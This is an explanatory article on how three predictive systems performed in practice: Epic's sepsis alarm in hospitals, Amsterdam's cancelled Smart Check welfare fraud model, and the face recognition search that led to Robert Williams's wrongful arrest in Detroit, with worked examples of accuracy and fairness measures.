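In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had not helped develop it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours, and about 7% of stays met at least one of these definitions.

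The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic's internal documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

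With the alarm set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%

Precision = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

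A nurse who responded to an alarm therefore had about a one in eight chance of finding a patient with sepsis. Stays without an alarm were only slightly less likely to involve sepsis than the average stay (5.4% compared with 6.6%). Across the hospital, the model flagged about 22 stays a day. Fewer than three of these involved sepsis, and the model missed about five other cases a day.

Most of the correct alarms would have made little difference either. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics. That is one in every 38 of all flagged stays, including the false alarms. Such a low rate encourages alarm fatigue, in which staff who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore every alarm, including the few that matter.

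### Why Epic's figures were so much better

Epic had trained the model to predict cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, told the University of Michigan that billing varies between hospitals and departments, so billing codes are a poor record of who had sepsis. Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

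The definition of sepsis can change the result considerably. When Dutta and colleagues scored a later version of the model on the same 198,494 encounters under three standard definitions, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The model did not have its best precision under the definition with the highest AUC, because that definition counted the fewest cases. But the 0.09 spread in AUC is smaller than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, so the definition probably explains only part of that gap.

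Hospitals also treat different patients, which is a form of distribution shift. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the first version of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of only 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

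Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which often show that a doctor already suspects an infection. Researchers call this label leakage, because the input reveals part of the answer the model is supposed to predict.

Suppose a ward has 100 patients, and ten of them will meet the criteria for sepsis at 6 p.m. By 4 p.m. doctors have ordered antibiotics for eight of those ten, and for nine of the other 90 because of ordinary infections. A "model" that sets off an alarm whenever someone orders antibiotics has a sensitivity of 80% and appears to give two hours' warning. Counting ties as half, its AUC is:

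AUC = 0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

Yet every correct alarm comes after a doctor has decided to treat the patient, and no alarm goes off for the two patients the doctors missed. If the test uses only scores from before the orders, all 100 patients have the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for the first version of Epic's model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a clinician might already suspect sepsis.

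| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria. Once the researchers removed the scores that came after an order, the model did no better than chance.

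Leakage doesn't account for the whole drop, because less information is available early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, patient characteristics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which fits the explanation that Epic's model relied partly on clinicians' own suspicions. The timing of the scores is the best supported of these explanations, because the hospital and the definition of sepsis stayed the same throughout the comparison.

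### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's objection that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. Epic said this threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that customers could see how the model worked.

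The point about the 183 patients is fair, since earlier treatment might have saved some of them. The objection to the threshold is weaker. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan Medicine's own operations committee had chosen a score of 6 for its alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

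Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. It also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

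An early independent test in 2025 covered about 35,000 emergency visits at one hospital and found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the first version. Broader tests followed in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at the first four health systems in the table below. Dutta and colleagues studied Mass General Brigham. The Tufts figures come from a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

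| Health system | Trained locally | AUC per stay | Alarm score | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Yes | 0.82 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 0.85 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | Yes | 0.90 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | Yes | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

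The second version is clearly better. On the same patients at the first four systems, the first version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision was 7 to 14%. The second version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. For the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so the model may still depend on clinicians' suspicions in some places.

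The sensitivity figures for the first four systems also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model gives no usable warning for those patients, its sensitivity there is about 42%, not 60%.

### One good score per stay, many false alarms

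Most of these tests use a single score for each stay, usually the highest. But staff receive alarms throughout the stay, and Tuttle and colleagues argue that using a single score makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, their own per-stay analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay.

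They therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. By this measure, the AUC at Tufts fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alarms for each correct one. Other hospital systems did better on similar measures. Mass General Brigham had an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, perhaps because it had trained the model on its own patients. The Tufts analysis also skipped the first two hours after admission and averaged the results of separate hours, which may have made the task harder.

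Many hospitals mute a patient's alarms for a period after the first one. This reduces interruptions, but at Tufts an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC to 0.53. A false alarm in the morning can mute a correct one that afternoon. A hospital could let an alarm through during the muted period if the score rises sharply, though it would need to test that rule too.

### Whether an alarm saves lives

A model can predict sepsis well without helping patients, if staff ignore it or would have acted just as quickly without it. The best-known evidence of benefit concerns a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by TREWS before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found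 that mortality in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

This is more than anyone has shown for Epic's second version, but it doesn't prove that TREWS saved those lives. The study compared patients whose alerts clinicians answered quickly with patients whose alerts they didn't. Clinicians may respond faster when the signs are obvious or the ward is well staffed, and those patients may do better anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the health record contains.

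A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because an alarm campaign can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital switched on the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, so extra mild diagnoses could have contributed to the fall. If 15 of 100 patients with sepsis die before the change, mortality is 15%. If staff then recognise 50 more patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies, mortality falls by more than a quarter, to 16 in 150 or 10.7%, even if the alarm saves nobody.

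Random assignment avoids both problems because chance decides which patients or wards get the alarm. Tarabichi and colleagues used it in one emergency department to test an alert based on Epic's first version. The alert also went to pharmacists. In 2022 they reported that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. So even a weak model may help when hospitals organize a good response to its alerts. But the trial had about 600 patients, too few to determine the effect on deaths, and the result may not apply to wards where a different team receives the alarms.

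### Silent trials and local tests

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and records its scores without showing them to anyone. Mass General Brigham did this at nine hospitals from March to August 2024, after training the model on about 250,000 encounters from the year before. A silent trial can reveal faults that old records would not show, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model late. It also keeps the alarms from affecting the test results. Live alarms can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, a false alarm may then be counted as correct.

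Wong, Currey and colleagues faced this risk because the alarms were already in use at their four systems. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. They could not silence both versions for a cleaner test because staff depended on the alarms.

The range of alarm scores in the table shows why each hospital needs its own test. To catch 60% of cases, the alarm had to be set at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's setting, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's. Hospitals should also test the alarm separately on different groups of patients. At Tufts, it caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases. It also went off for nearly a third of the older patients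 without sepsis.

Many hospitals don't run such tests. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "check" could mean anything from a silent trial to a quick look at old records, so the share that tests thoroughly is probably lower. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed has no way to find out whether the hospital had an alarm or had tested it.

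### Setting the alarm to suit the staff

The statistically best threshold may be unworkable. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and false alarms. It caught 82.4% of cases with a precision of 11.4%, but it flagged 21.2% of all encounters, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend about 42 hours a day to find 28 or 29 cases.

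A hospital can instead start with the number of patients its nurses have time to examine, use the silent trial to find the score cutoff that produces that many alarms, and then decide whether the number of missed cases is acceptable. If it isn't, the hospital needs more staff or a better model. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier project in which a failed alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The team therefore chose a stricter setting for the replacement and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just short of its 80% target.

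Hospitals can also match their response to an alarm to the strength of the evidence. In the four-system study, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who would develop it at any point in the rest of the stay. Those odds may justify putting a patient on a watchlist or asking a nurse for a short bedside check, but they don't justify giving antibiotics automatically, because most of the patients would receive a drug they didn't need.

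### Monitoring and updates

A model that passes its local test can get worse as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Mass General Brigham calculated the AUC and a measure of precision every week during its silent trial and found no drift, but the trial lasted only six months. Hospitals also need to count alarms. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier research in which the first version ranked patients about equally well with and without Covid-19, but the number of alarms differed greatly. A hospital that tracked only the AUC could have missed a sudden increase in nurses' workload.

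Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the alarms, because successful early treatment can look like a false alarm in the record. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that such problems have no standard solution. A hospital can have doctors review a sample of flagged and unflagged records by hand, which is slow but doesn't rely on the automatic definition of sepsis alone.

Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a new model that needs testing. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on plans that let manufacturers of AI medical devices make approved changes without a new application each time. Such a plan describes the intended changes, how they will be tested, and their likely benefits and risks. The guidance addresses manufacturers, so a hospital that changes an alarm threshold or retrains a model on its own patients still needs its own process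 for controlling changes. The four health systems that adopted Epic's second version kept the first running silently, which let researchers compare the two on the same patients. A hospital can do the same to decide whether to keep an update.

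## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Welfare offices also use predictive models to decide whom to examine, but a fraud investigation can harm an innocent person far more than a nurse's bedside check can. The best-known Dutch case became public in 2019. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and in 2021 the entire government resigned. This account comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists.

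From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to give welfare recipients risk scores and investigated those with the highest scores (*rotterdam risk score*). According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model used people's clothing and fluency in Dutch, and it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

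Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city repeatedly tested the model for bias, asked outsiders for advice and gave journalists the code, but still cancelled the project after a live pilot.

### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed in the meantime. In more than half of these investigations, investigators find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

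Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, after an application is flagged, one investigator checks whether the flag is reasonable, another investigates, and a third employee decides on the application.

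The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as inputs such as postcodes that can suggest a person's ethnic background.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

Total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a starting value that is the same for everyone, x₁ to x₁₅ are the inputs, and each f is a curve learned from past cases. Training builds the curves in many small steps. Each step adjusts the curve for one input to correct some of the remaining errors, then training moves on to the next input. Some versions also add contributions from pairs of inputs. A standard formula converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

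Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The contributions for an invented applicant could look like this:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.40 |
| Has received benefits before | +0.35 |
| Has few assets | −0.20 |
| Has three addresses on file | +0.60 |
| The other 12 inputs together | +0.10 |
| Total | 0.45 |

A total of 0.45 gives a score of 0.61. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so it would flag this application. Without the addresses, the score would be 0.46 and the application wouldn't be flagged. A caseworker can see from the model that the addresses made the difference, but not whether the applicant is hiding something or has been sleeping at friends' homes because they can't afford rent.

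### Why past investigations are a poor record of fraud

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. This label covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted to Lighthouse that staff applied it subjectively.

The records also cover only people whom someone chose to investigate. More than half of the training cases had the "investigation-worthy" label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. Nobody knows how many errors there were among people who were never investigated.

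Uneven investigation can make one group look riskier than another. Suppose investigators examine 100 people from each of two groups, and 40 in each group have made a serious error. If they search the first group more thoroughly, they might find 90% of its errors but only 60% of the second group's, and so record 36 and 24. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as one and a half times as risky. Testing the model against the same records will seem to confirm this, and a fairness measure calculated from them can't reveal the problem, because every error the investigators missed counts as a correct application.

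The city consulted Sennay Ghebreab's laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. Ghebreab warned that a model trained on historical decisions can reproduce historical biases. Choosing people at random and investigating them all equally thoroughly would produce better labels, but it would mean investigating many people without any reason to suspect them.

### The reviewers and the Participation Council

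The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council advised the city to stop the project in March 2022.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

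The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, most fraud flags are likely to be false, as most of the alerts from Epic's sepsis alarm were. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags would be false if those mistakes are counted as correct flags. But many of the people it correctly flagged would have made mistakes rather than committed fraud.

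The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but continued with the project. The Participation Council stopped taking part after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot for the city, doubts that the council would have supported any version. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

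### Four ways to measure fairness

To compare groups, the city sorted applications into four kinds. True positives (TP) are flagged applications that warranted investigation, and false positives (FP) are flagged applications that didn't. True negatives (TN) are unflagged applications that didn't warrant investigation, and false negatives (FN) are unflagged applications that did.

The table shows four measures that Lighthouse calculated for the original model. In the formulas, "all" means every application from the group.

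| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the group | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: chance that a correct application gets flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

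The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision, because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which spreads the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. Staff can calculate this measure by investigating only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were correct.

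But the false positive share can understate the risk to honest people. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged when all applications are counted, and 70% more likely when only correct applications are. The figures differ because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications counted as correct. The table implies that about 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data and 47% of Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. Both shares are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the table's percentages don't describe the risk to an ordinary applicant.

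### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 100 applications warrant investigation, and in group B, 200 do. In each group, a model catches 60% of these applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 9% | 8% |
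| Precision | 40% | 60% |

An honest applicant faces the same risk in either group, yet a flag is right 40% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. The difference follows from the formula for precision:

Precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of applications in the group that warrant investigation. If both groups have the same s and f but different b, their precision must also differ, unless the model never wrongly flags an application or never flags one that warrants investigation.

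Lighthouse describes the conflict between equal false positive rates and equal precision as mathematically guaranteed, but both can be equal if sensitivity is allowed to differ. In the example, the model could keep the false positive rate at 10% and precision at 50% in both groups, but only by catching 90% of the cases in group A and 40% in group B. Few officials would call that fair, so in practice they have to choose which kind of equality matters most, even if better engineering reduces errors for everyone.

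### What reweighting changed

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

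The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, whereas the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals and men more often. So Smart Check did not simply copy the errors the city found in its caseworkers' screening, although models can inherit biases from past decisions.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. This changes how much each past case counts when the model learns, without changing the case or its label. A common formula is:

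Weight = expected number of cases / actual number of cases

The expected number is how many cases there would be if the label were equally common in every group. Suppose the data covers 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled "investigation-worthy", and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled. The expected number of labelled cases is then 50 in each group, so each labelled Western case counts 50/40 = 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 50/60 ≈ 0.83 times. The weights are reversed for cases without the label. The model then learns from data in which nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam shifted its weights in these directions, though not necessarily by this formula.

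After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Reweighting did not reduce the bias against men, and it widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the groups overall would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups within them, such as women with a migration background. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes an earlier project at the City of Amsterdam, from 2020, in which a researcher found that formulas meant to make models fairer don't always work. How much they reduced accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

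Lighthouse found the effect on parents, which the city's own bias analysis had not examined, without access to individual records. Data protection law kept the city from handing them over, so Lighthouse sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

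### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers' method, and its flags were about as likely to be justified. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project.

The bias had also reversed:

| Who or what did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
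|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, in which case weights chosen for the old data could have overcorrected. Chance may also explain some of the change.

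Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, given that cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. If half the training cases and 7% of real ones warrant investigation, and nothing else differs, a real applicant with a score of 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the bias.

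The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but its analysis of bias was inconclusive. The evidence for comparing the model with caseworkers is weak. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would leave only earlier results for comparison. However, the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications.

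In September 2025, the Algorithm Register listed Smart Check as "Out of use", but the entry still included the optimistic claim that the model could identify better than staff which applications to investigate.

### Whether 1,600 applications were enough

Neither the city's account nor Lighthouse's written analysis gives the number of applications the model flagged in the pilot or the number of flags investigators confirmed, although Lighthouse published the underlying tables with its code. The significance of a 22% difference depends on these counts.

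Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.25%). The difference is 2.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +5.3. This range includes zero, so chance alone could explain the gap. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the ratio would be about the same, but the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

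Testing many groups also makes chance findings more likely. Lighthouse compared eight demographic divisions. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The divisions overlap, so the true chance is probably lower.

The small sample therefore makes the reversal uncertain, but it doesn't show that the model was fair. De Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, another year would have brought roughly 4,000 to 6,000 more applications and made the intervals about half as wide. That might have been enough to tell whether the model discriminated between men and women, but probably not whether it discriminated against a small group such as migrant women in one part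 of the city.

### Whether the tests worked or the aim was wrong

One reading is that the safeguards worked. The city set conditions in advance, measured the results and stopped when it could not meet those conditions. It spent about €500,000 on staff time and other costs, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, and avoided putting a doubtful system into permanent use. Rotterdam, by contrast, had used its model for years without testing it for bias.

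People who worked on Smart Check have criticised the decision to stop, because the city returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, called it "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their point about bias is strong. But a fault in a model affects every applicant, and the pilot gave no clear evidence that Smart Check offset that risk by finding more of the right cases.

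The other reading is that no test could have justified the project. De Zwart argued that it is wrong to use data about past behaviour to judge what an individual will do. The Participation Council held that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate, and that it had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

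The pilot's results don't show which of these views is right. Its failure supports the council's warning about bias, but the council objected to profiling welfare applicants at all, so it would presumably have opposed an accurate model too. The city's decision to stop shows that it was willing to act on bad results, but doesn't show that it was right to start the pilot. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks public algorithms, takes a position in between, accepting profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

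The council's early advice was useful because it identified age as a discriminatory input and raised the low rate of fraud more than a year before the pilot. If the city had settled the questions the council raised before continuing development, elected members could have debated whether to profile applicants at all. The city could also have run the corrected model silently on new applications first, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis alarm. A silent trial might have revealed the excess of flags and the reversed bias before any flag affected a real applicant.

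### What Amsterdam and other agencies have done since

The elected city council backed the decision to stop in April 2024. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again. By then the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam proposed adding random checks to those prompted by a specific signal, to find out whether bias plays a role in its investigations. This addresses part of the labelling problem, because random checks also find errors among people nobody suspected, but they can't correct for investigators who search some people more thoroughly than others.

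The Participation Council no longer exists. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished it in January 2024, saying an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly, and did not mention Smart Check. Former members can't join the new Advisory Council under the rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), which excludes the people who had spent months questioning the city about its model. Rotterdam has an advisory council for algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, but its annual report describes a panel of academic experts, not people who receive benefits.

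Other audits now cover more of the process. Algorithm Audit examined bias related to migration background in another Dutch agency's checks on student grants, looking separately at the risk profile, the staff's manual selection and students' objections. Such an audit can show whether a difference begins with the model or with the people who use it, and whether those affected manage to contest the result.

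Dutch authorities have plenty of written guidance. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists a 2021 national guide to preventing discrimination, Amsterdam's own 2022 Fairness Handbook and several practical aids published since 2024. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argues that such policies still don't protect people enough against discriminatory risk profiles. Smart Check supports part of that argument, because the city followed most of the available advice and still could not show that its model was fair.

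Amsterdam still uses other algorithms. Weeks before it stopped Smart Check, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) told the city's audit office that giving up algorithms altogether would be neither possible nor desirable. In May 2026 the Algorithm Register described a system for benefits to self-employed people that compares an applicant's answers with other records and automatically grants about 5% of applications. An employee assesses the rest in the ordinary way, so the system can speed up a payment without making anyone a suspect. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

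## Wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

A wrong result from a face recognition search can put an innocent person in jail. Police run these searches when a camera has recorded a suspect whose name they don't know. Software compares the suspect's face with stored photographs, such as mugshots and driving licence photos, and lists the people who look most similar. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after such a search, in what is believed to be the first known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States.

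The most detailed accounts come from Williams's lawsuit. *First Amended Complaint* (ACLU, 2023) sets out the allegations of his lawyers, who included the American Civil Liberties Union. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) reviews the face recognition search, and King wrote it as Williams's paid expert. Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no court tested these accounts at trial, but King relied largely on police records and sworn testimony.

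### From a blurred image to an arrest

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A salesperson had spoken to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The city's police did nothing for five months, then sent three frames from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a search.

The camera had filmed the man from above, with his face in shadow. King estimates that the face in the chosen frame measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Face recognition vendors had told him that some systems work reliably with 35 pixels between the eyes, if the light and angle are good. The state analyst rated the image "poor" but still searched with it.

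The gallery held about 49 million photographs. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates, and a separate FBI system returned none. Williams was ninth on one list and absent from the other. The matching photograph came from an expired licence. His newer licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm listed it. King considers this an obvious sign that the match was doubtful.

The analyst compared the faces by eye, although eight of the 13 features on her form were at least partly hidden or out of view. Her supervisor received only the two pictures, without the other candidates, and approved the match four minutes later. The report to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detroit's face recognition staff forwarded the report to the detective without doing their own comparison of the faces.

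According to the complaint, the shop's employees did not take part in the photo line-up that followed, so Detective Donald Bussa showed the six photographs to a security consultant who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had produced a match. She looked at a still from the video while choosing, with Bussa standing nearby, and picked Williams. Her choice added almost no evidence to the analyst's, because both women had compared Williams's licence photographs with the same poor footage.

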